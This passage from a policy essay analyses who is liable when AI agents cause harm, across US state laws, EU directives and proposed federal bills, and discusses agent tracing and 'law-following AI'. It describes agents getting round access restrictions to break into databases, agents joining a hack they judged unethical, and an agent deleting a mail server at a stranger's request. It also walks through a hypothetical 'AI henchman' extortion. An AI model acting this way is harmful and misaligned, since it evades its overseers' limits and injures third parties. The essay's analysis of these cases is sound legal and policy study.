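Most of these laws concern hacking or harm to a private person, and the exporter's forbidden sale is neither. To compare the laws, suppose that in each of the four test cases the agent also breaks into a rival's customer database to look for buyers. In the ordered case, the manager told the agent to break in. In the goal-only case, the manager set only the revenue target. In the unmonitored case, the manager switched off the logs after a warning that the agent might be entering other firms' systems. In the unforeseen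 case, the manager had restricted the agent's access and the agent got round the restriction.

### California's AB 316

AB 316 added a section to California's Civil Code on 1 January 2026. In lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, the defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The section leaves every other defence in place, and it expressly lets defendants offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The plaintiff still has to prove the whole claim. In a negligence case, that means proving that carelessness caused a foreseeable kind of harm. A firm that took reasonable care can still win, so Mills (2026) overstates the law in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* by writing that AB 316 assigns liability to the deploying firm when its agent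 causes harm.

California's AB 316 stops a defendant from treating the agent as a separate wrongdoer. Suppose an agent causes someone $1 million in pain and suffering, and the operator persuades the jury that 60% of the fault was the agent's. In California, each defendant pays for this kind of loss only in proportion to its own fault. The operator would pay $400,000 and nobody would pay the other $600,000, a result that AB 316 should rule out.

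It is less clear how judges will separate the banned defence from the permitted argument about foreseeability, since both may rest on the same facts. The exporter cannot argue that it owes nothing because the agent decided on the break-in by itself. But it can try to show that it had no reason to expect a break-in by producing test results in which the agent always respected its restrictions, since those results are evidence of the exporter's own care.

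If the rival sued in California, AB 316 would make little difference in the ordered case, because the manager's instruction is enough to establish fault. In the goal-only case, the rival would have to show that a careful firm would have limited the agent's methods or checked them. The break-ins of 2026 make that easier to argue. The unmonitored exporter would probably lose, because it was warned and responded by removing its means of checking. In the unforeseen case, the exporter could still win by proving that its restrictions were reasonable.

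### Utah's rule on generative AI

Utah adopted its rule earlier, in 2024. A company accused of breaking a statute enforced by the state's consumer protection division cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI "made the violative statement" or "undertook the violative act". Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would fail under this rule.

However, the state must still prove the violation, which can require proving the seller's state of mind. Utah's main consumer statute lists many deceptive practices that are violations only if the seller acts "knowingly or intentionally". Suppose a shop's chatbot tells customers that a heater has passed a safety test it never took. The shop cannot defend itself by saying that the chatbot made the claim, but it can still argue that nobody at the shop knew the claim was false. A shop that never reads its chatbot's conversations can say this truthfully.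 The rule would therefore be more effective if Utah combined it with a standard of reasonable care, or let courts treat information in the chatbot's files as known to the shop.

Under a provision that the same 2024 act added to Utah's criminal code, a person can be guilty of an offence if they commit it with the aid of generative AI, or if they intentionally prompt or otherwise cause the AI to commit it. This resembles section 2(b) of the federal criminal code but mentions generative AI, so a prosecutor need not argue that a machine can be an innocent agent. The provision covers the manager who ordered the break-in. The word "intentionally" probably excludes the other three managers, though the one who set a revenue target could be covered if there is evidence that they meant the agent to reach it by hacking.

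### AI personhood and empty companies

A defendant could blame an AI more effectively if the AI were a legal person, because a victim might then have to sue software that owned nothing. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. Bills in Ohio and Missouri would also prevent an AI system from owning property or serving as a company's director or manager, and would make its owner or user responsible for the harm it causes.

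The Missouri bill lapsed when the 2025 session ended. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced that September, has until the end of 2026 to pass.

The ban on personhood addresses a danger that is still remote, since courts have shown no interest in treating AI as a person. The bills' provisions on undercapitalised companies address a more practical way to avoid liability. The exporter could put its sales agent in a subsidiary with $1,000 in the bank, and a rival who won a judgment against the subsidiary would collect almost nothing. Under the bills, a court could make the parent company pay if the parent had deliberately underfunded the subsidiary to avoid liability.

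American courts can already "pierce the corporate veil" in this way but are often reluctant to. In Walkovszky v. Carlton (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided his business among ten companies, most of them with two cabs and only the minimum insurance. A pedestrian injured by one of the cabs tried to hold the owner personally liable. The state's highest court held that minimum insurance and a divided fleet were not sufficient grounds. An AI business is even easier to divide than a taxi fleet, because copying an agent into another company costs almost nothing.

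The Ohio and Missouri bills would still require proof that the parent deliberately underfunded the subsidiary. A rival could probably find such proof in the goal-only and unmonitored cases if the exporter had moved the agent soon after a complaint, but it would be much harder to find if the subsidiary had been small from the start. The clause on owners and users would be easier for the rival to use. Read literally, it makes the exporter responsible for the break-in in all four cases, however careful the exporter was, which goes well beyond AB 316.

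### European rules on foreign systems and defective software

A company can also try to avoid a law by running its AI in another country. The EU's AI Act applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. According to its recitals, this rule is meant to prevent circumvention. They give the example of an EU company that hires a foreign contractor to do work with a high-risk AI system. The contractor sends back only the results, so the system never enters the EU.

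If a French employer pays a firm in Singapore to rank job applicants, the firm must comply with the AI Act because the employer uses the ranking in France. Unlike the general anti-abuse rules in tax law, the Act does not require officials to find that avoidance was a purpose of the arrangement. The recital is slightly narrower than the article because it refers to output "intended to be used" in the Union. A foreign provider might rely on that phrase if its customer forwarded the results to France without telling it.

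The Act regulates AI systems but does not provide compensation for their victims, and for most purposes the exporter's instructions to its agent would not matter under it. The Act's list of high-risk systems covers fields such as recruitment and policing, and probably does not include sales agents. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that the EU has begun to enforce duties to disclose certain AI interactions and label AI-generated content, and that more consequential rules for high-risk systems are still to come.

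The new Product Liability Directive provides compensation for damage caused by defective products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The court also presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

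Under the directive, a machine's learning does not relieve its maker of responsibility. A court assessing a product must consider its ability to keep learning after sale, and according to a recital, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The family of a child hurt by the robot toy that learned a new way of running would have a good claim. The executive stuck in the adaptive lift would not, because the directive covers injury, property damage and loss of private data but not lost business. The toy's maker might still escape liability if it could show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may limit that defence.

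The directive does not help the rival in any of the four cases, because only individuals can claim under it, it excludes data used for business, and the exporter is usually not the agent's manufacturer.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped with claims against users as well as manufacturers. If a claimant proved a breach of a duty of care, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. This presumption would have helped in the unmonitored case, where the exporter's carelessness is obvious but the missing logs make it hard to show what difference monitoring would have made. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims against operators who are merely careless still depend on the law of each member state.

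### The AI Agent Accountability Act

American law is just as unsettled about who is liable. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) cites Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, who said it remains unclear whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions.

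On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill on liability for hacking by AI agents. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which now requires prosecutors to prove intentional access. The bill would make both operators and developers liable in criminal and civil cases. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), federal and state attorneys general could bring cases under it, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

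Published accounts of the bill differ on what an operator has to know to be liable. According to Mills, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. In 葉's account, the operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause such damage or loss. Hawley had described the plan differently two days before the reports of the hearing appeared. Roll Call summarises his version as liability for users who deploy agents recklessly. The outcome of most of the test cases depends on which version applies.

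| What the prosecutor must prove | Ordered | Goal-only | Unmonitored | Unforeseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator knowingly ran the agent, and the agent was reckless | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| The operator knew the agent would recklessly cause damage | Liable | Not liable without evidence of that knowledge | Possibly liable, through willful blindness | Not liable |
| The operator was reckless in deploying the agent | Liable | Depends on the warning signs | Probably liable | Not liable |

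The first version is close to strict liability, since everyone who uses an agent knows they are running it. It also requires a court to decide whether software was reckless. The OpenAI agents that joined the Hugging Face break-in despite recognising that it was unethical might count as reckless. But a careful operator could then become a criminal because of what its agent had "thought". The third version avoids this problem and works best against laundering, because the court examines the human's decision to use the agent, and a manager who had ignored a warning would be liable.

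The accounts agree more closely about developers. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, and it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. After the incidents of 2026, any leading developer has reason to know this, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. The same standard would apply whatever the exporter's manager had done, although an agent that breaks in when ordered to may reveal a different weakness from one that gets round its restrictions unprompted.

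Reasonable safeguards are a familiar standard in civil negligence. Imprisoning developers who fail to meet that standard is a larger step, because a developer could commit a crime without being aware of any risk. Congress would need to define the safeguards clearly enough for developers to know in advance what the law requires.

### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act the following week. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

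If the draft covers the break-in, the rival could recover from the developer in all four cases. This would help the rival most in the unforeseen case, where a negligence claim against the exporter may fail and leave the rival to bear the loss. The result is odd in the ordered case, because the manager wanted the break-in, but the rival might prefer to sue the developer, which is richer and cannot defend itself by proving care. Unless the developer could then recover the money from the exporter, the exporter could leave the developer to pay, even though the rule is meant to stop companies from blaming machines.

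The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes a model bill for American states that would let a victim recover the full amount from any responsible developer, distributor or deployer. Each one's final share would depend on its actual contribution to the harm, so a manager who ordered a break-in should bear most of the cost. Like AB 316, the model bill bars the defence that an AI "acted on its own". It also voids contracts in which a developer of the most advanced models shifts its liability to its business customers. Otherwise, a developer could comply with a strict law and still pass the cost to a small firm through its terms of service.

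### Costs for developers, small users and open models

Many Republicans worry that new liability would slow American companies. At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Joni Ernst of Iowa said the country must keep innovating and not fall behind China, Roll Call reports. The AI LEAD Act, an earlier bill, would apply product liability to AI. In a summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, its supporters argue that the bill would not prescribe how companies build their systems, and that the prospect of paying for harm would encourage companies to build safer ones.

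This answers fears of detailed regulation well but answers Ernst only in part. Under a rule like the CLAIM Act's, a developer that has taken every sensible precaution still pays, and it may withdraw a useful product if it cannot charge enough to cover the claims. But somebody bears the cost of the harm under any rule, and without strict liability it falls on victims like the rival, who cannot make the agent safer. In support of a second model bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence about design and training is inside the developer's laboratory. That bill limits strict liability to catastrophic harm, so it would not affect most developers' ordinary business.

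The case for liability without fault is much weaker in criminal law. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online post, proposed it for crimes. One commenter compared an AI to straying farm animals, whose owner has to pay for the neighbour's ruined crops but is not guilty of trespass. The comparison seems right when the harm was unforeseen, but it would be too lenient for a farmer who opened the gate. The law already has ways to punish a manager who does the equivalent with an AI.

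Small businesses object that AB 316 applies to a florist with a chatbot as well as to a bank, even though the florist cannot inspect the model. The florist can still defend itself by showing that it took ordinary care, which might mean choosing a reputable product and responding to complaints. The AI LEAD Act would give deployers more protection. According to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer was available and able to pay. Deployers would remain liable for unauthorised modifications and misuse.

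That protection would also help some people it should not. The manager who set only a revenue target did not modify the agent and could deny misusing it. If the developer were solvent, the exporter might be dismissed from the rival's lawsuit and keep what it earned from the stolen data. Congress could protect the florist without protecting the exporter by barring dismissal of any deployer that ignored a warning or profited from the harm.

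Open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, are the hardest to fit into these schemes. Axios gives the example of a business that builds an agent on an open model hosted in the cloud. If the agent harms another company, the model's developer, the cloud host and the business could each say that one of the others should pay. The developer cannot monitor the agent or switch it off, and users can remove its safeguards. According to 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models, arguing that they strengthen defences and transparency. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that they do.

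Liability could act like a ban for a developer that gives its model away and earns nothing to pay claims with. The EU's Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds that software into a product and sells it is liable for the defects. This puts the cost on a business that earns money from the product and can test it before selling it.

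The Future of Life Institute's model product liability bill is stricter. It treats the developer of an advanced AI model as the manufacturer unless someone else has altered the model both substantially and unforeseeably. People routinely remove the safeguards from open models, so a developer would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable. The developer might therefore remain liable for a break-in by an agent even if the exporter's manager had deliberately removed the agent's safeguards.

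## Agents with no identifiable owner, and duties before the act

Even under the strictest liability rule, a victim needs to find a defendant who can pay. Suppose the rival whose customer database the agent entered has only its own server logs, which record what the agent took and which network address it came from, but not who deployed it.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the evidence is split between the victim, who sees what the agent did, and the company hosting the model, which has logs linked to a customer's account but cannot easily tell which of its many sessions caused the harm. In the Hugging Face break-in, Hugging Face detected the intruder and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its own test. The source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

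Researchers have proposed that an authorised body, such as the police, plant a distinctive string of characters in something the agent is about to read. The agent passes the text to its model, so the string appears in the logs of the model's host. The host then searches the logs from a narrow period for the string and identifies the account. Because an operator could defeat this by having incoming text paraphrased, the researchers also developed markers made of features the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a phone call, so that removing them makes the agent worse at its job.

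The method works only while the agent is reading new material, and it does not cover models run on the operator's own computers. Krook notes that an open model may not require a user account, and that a user can spread a plan across several accounts. Even a successful search identifies only an account, which may belong to a shell company.

### How an agent loses its owner

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes three ways an AI can become untraceable. Its owner may lose track of it, like a pet without a tag. It may create another AI that carries no sign of its origin. Or an owner may deliberately make an AI untraceable and let it pay its own costs from an anonymous cryptocurrency address. Only the third is laundering, but a victim may be unable to tell which one happened.

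*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* points out that an owner may also die while the agent keeps operating. A human representative's authority normally ends when the representative learns of the employer's death, but an AI agent can go on selling as long as its computing is paid for. Dissolving a company can also leave an agent without an owner. Claimants can sue a Delaware corporation for three years after it dissolves, but an agent it left running could first cause harm after that period ends.

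Even a known operator may be out of reach in another country. A victim who wins a judgment still needs courts where the operator keeps its money to enforce it, and a prosecutor needs extradition. The EU's AI Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the Union, which gives regulators someone to contact, but an operator that is hiding will not appoint one.

Chains of agents make tracing even harder. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that creates 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and delegates work to open models of unknown origin. An investigator would need records from every link to find the person who gave the first instruction. A wrongdoer may not need an agent of their own. In a case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone else had asked it to.

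*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* would assign an ownerless AI to a traceable owner, who would take on its liabilities and taxes. This might work for an agent that earns money. But few people would volunteer to own one with only debts, so the state would have to shut it down or leave its victims unpaid.

### Companies without members

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law already lets software run a company with no human behind it. His method uses a limited liability company, whose owners are called members:

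1. A person forms the company and is its only member.
2. The operating agreement, which sets the company's internal rules, commits it to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person withdraws. The company still exists, so it can own property, make contracts and sue.

Under a uniform act that several states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override.

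Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, agreed in 2018 that such companies were possible and thought them dangerous. He argued that they would suit criminals because there would be no human to punish, and that the companies could easily move their business from one legal entity to another. He doubted that states would stop them, since states compete for incorporation fees and do not check who controls the companies they register.

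The lawyer Matthew Scherer rejects Bayern's reading of the statutes. A judge could reasonably agree with him, because legislatures wrote these laws for businesses with owners, and a court that applies substance over form would be reluctant to let the last owner's departure create a new kind of legal person. Laws that deny AI personhood do not clearly settle the matter, because the legal person here is the company. Ohio's bill would go further by also barring AI from managing a company.

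A memberless company is a poor tool for laundering responsibility. A founder who truly withdraws gives up the profits, and one who secretly keeps collecting them is a hidden owner whom investigators can trace through the payments. The founder also remains answerable for starting the program, as the convicted Tornado Cash developers were. The arrangement is more useful to someone who wants to cause harm than to someone who wants to profit. Victims can sue the company, but the founder may have left it with almost no assets.

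### Registering agents and recording who sent them

Several proposals would require someone to identify the responsible person before an agent acts. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes the most elaborate of these, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. An independent registry would link each agent to an identified legal person, and the agent would carry a signed credential setting out its authority. Software attached to the agent would check each significant act against machine-readable rules and could block it. An agent could delegate only part of its authority to a sub-agent. The sub-agent's acts would count as the registered person's, even after the sub-agent no longer existed.

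When the agents of two organisations deal with each other, each side would sign a record of the rules it applied and the decision it reached. The exporter's manager could not erase this evidence by switching off the exporter's logs, because the reseller's system would have a signed record too. But the shared records leave out the business content, so they might prove that the exporter's agent approved the sale without showing where the goods were going.

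An evader could stay unregistered and deal only with others who do not check registration, or register a shell company as the responsible person. According to the paper, the reduction in harm depends on how many participants register. The paper has no experimental results yet, although simulations are under way. Commercial pressure may encourage registration. Some banks already block outside agents from customer accounts, partly because there is no agreed standard for who is liable when an agent goes wrong. If banks admitted only registered agents, an unregistered one would struggle to do business.

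*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) suggests a lighter system that extends the existing technology for letting one app use another. The user would issue a digital credential that lets a website verify that its visitor is an AI agent, who it acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. A travel site could then see that an agent may book flights, and enforce a spending limit.

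The credential would be good evidence of what authority a manager gave and when the manager widened it. It would reveal less about a manager who authorised ordinary sales and then typed an impossible revenue target. Its value also depends on how thorough the check on the user's identity is. South and colleagues would allow a link to an email account, which an evader can open under a false name. An agent that can pass for a human could also present no credential.

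### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill's main purpose is to let consumers use AI agents to shop and manage accounts on large online platforms, which would have to admit the agents on the same terms as the user. In return, companies that provide the agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove those that broke the rules.

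*AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a summary by Senator Mark Warner's office of the June draft, describes duties that would make agents easier to trace. A user's agent would have to keep real-time records that identify it and its actions. It would also need the user's express consent to pass its authority to another agent, which would document each transfer of authority.

But the draft lets the user order the agent to delete its records. This protects privacy but also gives a user who expects an investigation a lawful way to destroy the evidence. Congress could require the provider to keep a sealed copy for a fixed period and release it only under a court order.

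The bill covers agents acting for individuals on large platforms, so the exporter's own sales agent would probably fall outside it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill also doesn't address an agent that controls the user's browser and appears to the platform as the user, which is how Perplexity's shopping assistant works. It doesn't settle who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions, either. In the firm's example, a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a far more expensive one than the user expected. The bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee.

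### Checks by banks and hosting companies

Even an anonymous agent needs money and computing power, so the law can require the firms that supply these to identify their customers. American banks already have to. When a company opens an account, the bank must generally identify each person who owns at least 25% of the company and one person with significant responsibility for running it. A memberless company has no owners to name, but it would still have to name a human manager.

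These records would connect an agent's payments to a person. But an evader can avoid this by paying someone to pose as the manager, much as Kerimov's nephew stood in for him at GVA Capital, or by holding cryptocurrency without using a bank. Company registers are little help, because in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a recent duty to report their real owners.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would then have a record of the customer's name, the means of payment and the dates when the agent was running. An evader could rent through an American front company, choose a host in a country without such a rule, or buy a computer. Buying a computer is the hardest to prevent, and it becomes more attractive as open models improve.

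All these checks help to establish who deployed or paid for an agent. They reveal little about what that person told it to do.

### AI henchmen and law-following agents

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should build agents that refuse to break the law. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and obey the law only when breaking it isn't worth the risk, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid attracting the police.

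AI henchmen would have several advantages over human accomplices. They would not testify in exchange for a lighter sentence, and their operator could erase their memories. They could work across borders and use software to hide their identity. They might conceal their crimes from their principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a market for AI henchmen, because every legal limit on an agent hinders something its principal wants.

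Their main example is set in 2028. A criminal gang tells an agent to join an online chat group for cryptocurrency investors, find members who have recently made large gains, and extort them. Kendall, who is 16, posts a screenshot showing that his $1,000 investment is now worth more than $100,000. The agent uses data brokers to match his email address to his real name and to find contact details for his family and classmates. It fabricates humiliating images of him and threatens to send them to all of these people unless he hands over 90% of his holdings within 24 hours. Kendall pays $90,000, which the agent passes to the gang through a service that hides where the money went.

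In principle this is the ordered case, and section 2(b) would cover the gang, but Kendall's problem is that nobody can find them. A law-following agent would have refused the order, so the extortion would not have happened.

O'Keefe and colleagues base their argument on the law of agency. A human agent has no duty to obey an unlawful instruction and is personally liable for carrying it out, so even a loyal employee has a reason to refuse. An AI agent has no personal liability to deter it, and the language models in the die-roll experiments followed dishonest orders far more often than people did. A principal who replaces staff with AI henchmen therefore removes people who might have refused. If the AI also refuses, the principal gains nothing by giving it the order.

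The benefit is greatest when there would be nobody to sue afterwards. In another of their examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably cover the damages. If the warden were an AI and the state were immune from suit, the prisoner might have no one to sue.

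O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties on the agent without giving it rights or legal personhood. They write that people do not blame a knife for a stabbing, but that if a knife could perceive that it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Humans would still be responsible for developing, deploying or using an agent that did not follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues favour a test before deployment for government agents with dangerous powers. They are unsure how far to regulate private companies in advance, and suggest options such as letting people cancel contracts that an AI henchman induced them to sign.

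A law-following agent would refuse in the exporter's ordered case. It would make the most difference in the goal-only case, where criminal law is weak, because it would pursue the target by lawful means and report that it had fallen short. In the unforeseen case, it would leave the buyer screening alone. Even with the screening off, it could decline the sale if it had enough information to recognise the buyer.

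A determined manager could keep the agent ignorant, for example by marking the reseller as "cleared" or by dividing the sale among several agents whose individual tasks look harmless. The agent would then be unwitting, like the nurse who was told the poison was medicine. But the manager would have to deceive it, and a false entry in the customer database is much better evidence of intent than a revenue target.

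### Unclear and conflicting laws

An agent can refuse unlawful orders only if it can tell which orders are unlawful. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict how a court would rule. The agent could not base its prediction on bribing the judge or hiding evidence, and some legal questions never reach a court. The judges in Epsilon's case disagreed about what the government had to prove, so an agent that refused every doubtful sale would turn away much lawful business. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent may sometimes have to take a legal risk.

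The agent could also ask its principal for clarification. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that agency law sometimes requires agents to do so. A manager who had been asked about the reseller could hardly claim ignorance afterwards.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) raises the harder problem of whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that followed only the letter might have approved Liberty Global's four-day tax plan, and would be very good at finding gaps in a prohibition. An agent that followed the spirit would have to work out what each law is for. The paper argues that this leads back to giving AI human values, which following the law was supposed to make unnecessary. The problem is smaller where the law itself bans evasion, as sanctions law does.

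Laws can also conflict. EU law forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions on Cuba. When the European subsidiary of an American company receives an order from Cuba, its agent may break American law by accepting the order and European law by refusing it because of the embargo. Developers could give agents separate rules for each country, but an operator could then lie about where the agent was working.

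### Altered models and agents that judge their users

An operator can retrain an open model until it stops refusing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making it an offence to knowingly possess a lawless agent, or designing AI chips that run only certified agents. Possession is hard to detect on a private computer, and criminalising it could catch researchers who study such agents. Chip controls would not affect hardware people already own. Kendall's extortionists would be among the first to use an altered model, so the proposal would restrain ordinary companies more than professional criminals.

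A law-following agent must also judge its user's intentions, often from a few lines of text. A novelist researching poisons might ask the same questions as a poisoner. An agent that refuses too readily denies honest people a useful service, while one that investigates its users first becomes a form of surveillance. O'Keefe and colleagues hope, however, that reliable agents would give the state less reason to monitor people.

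They also worry about concentrated power. If a single judge could change how every law-following agent in the country interpreted a statute, that judge's mistakes would affect all of them at once. They suggest sending such disputes to panels of randomly chosen judges. A panel could settle what a statute means for all agents, but a shopkeeper whose agent wrongly refuses a lawful sale needs an answer before the customer leaves.
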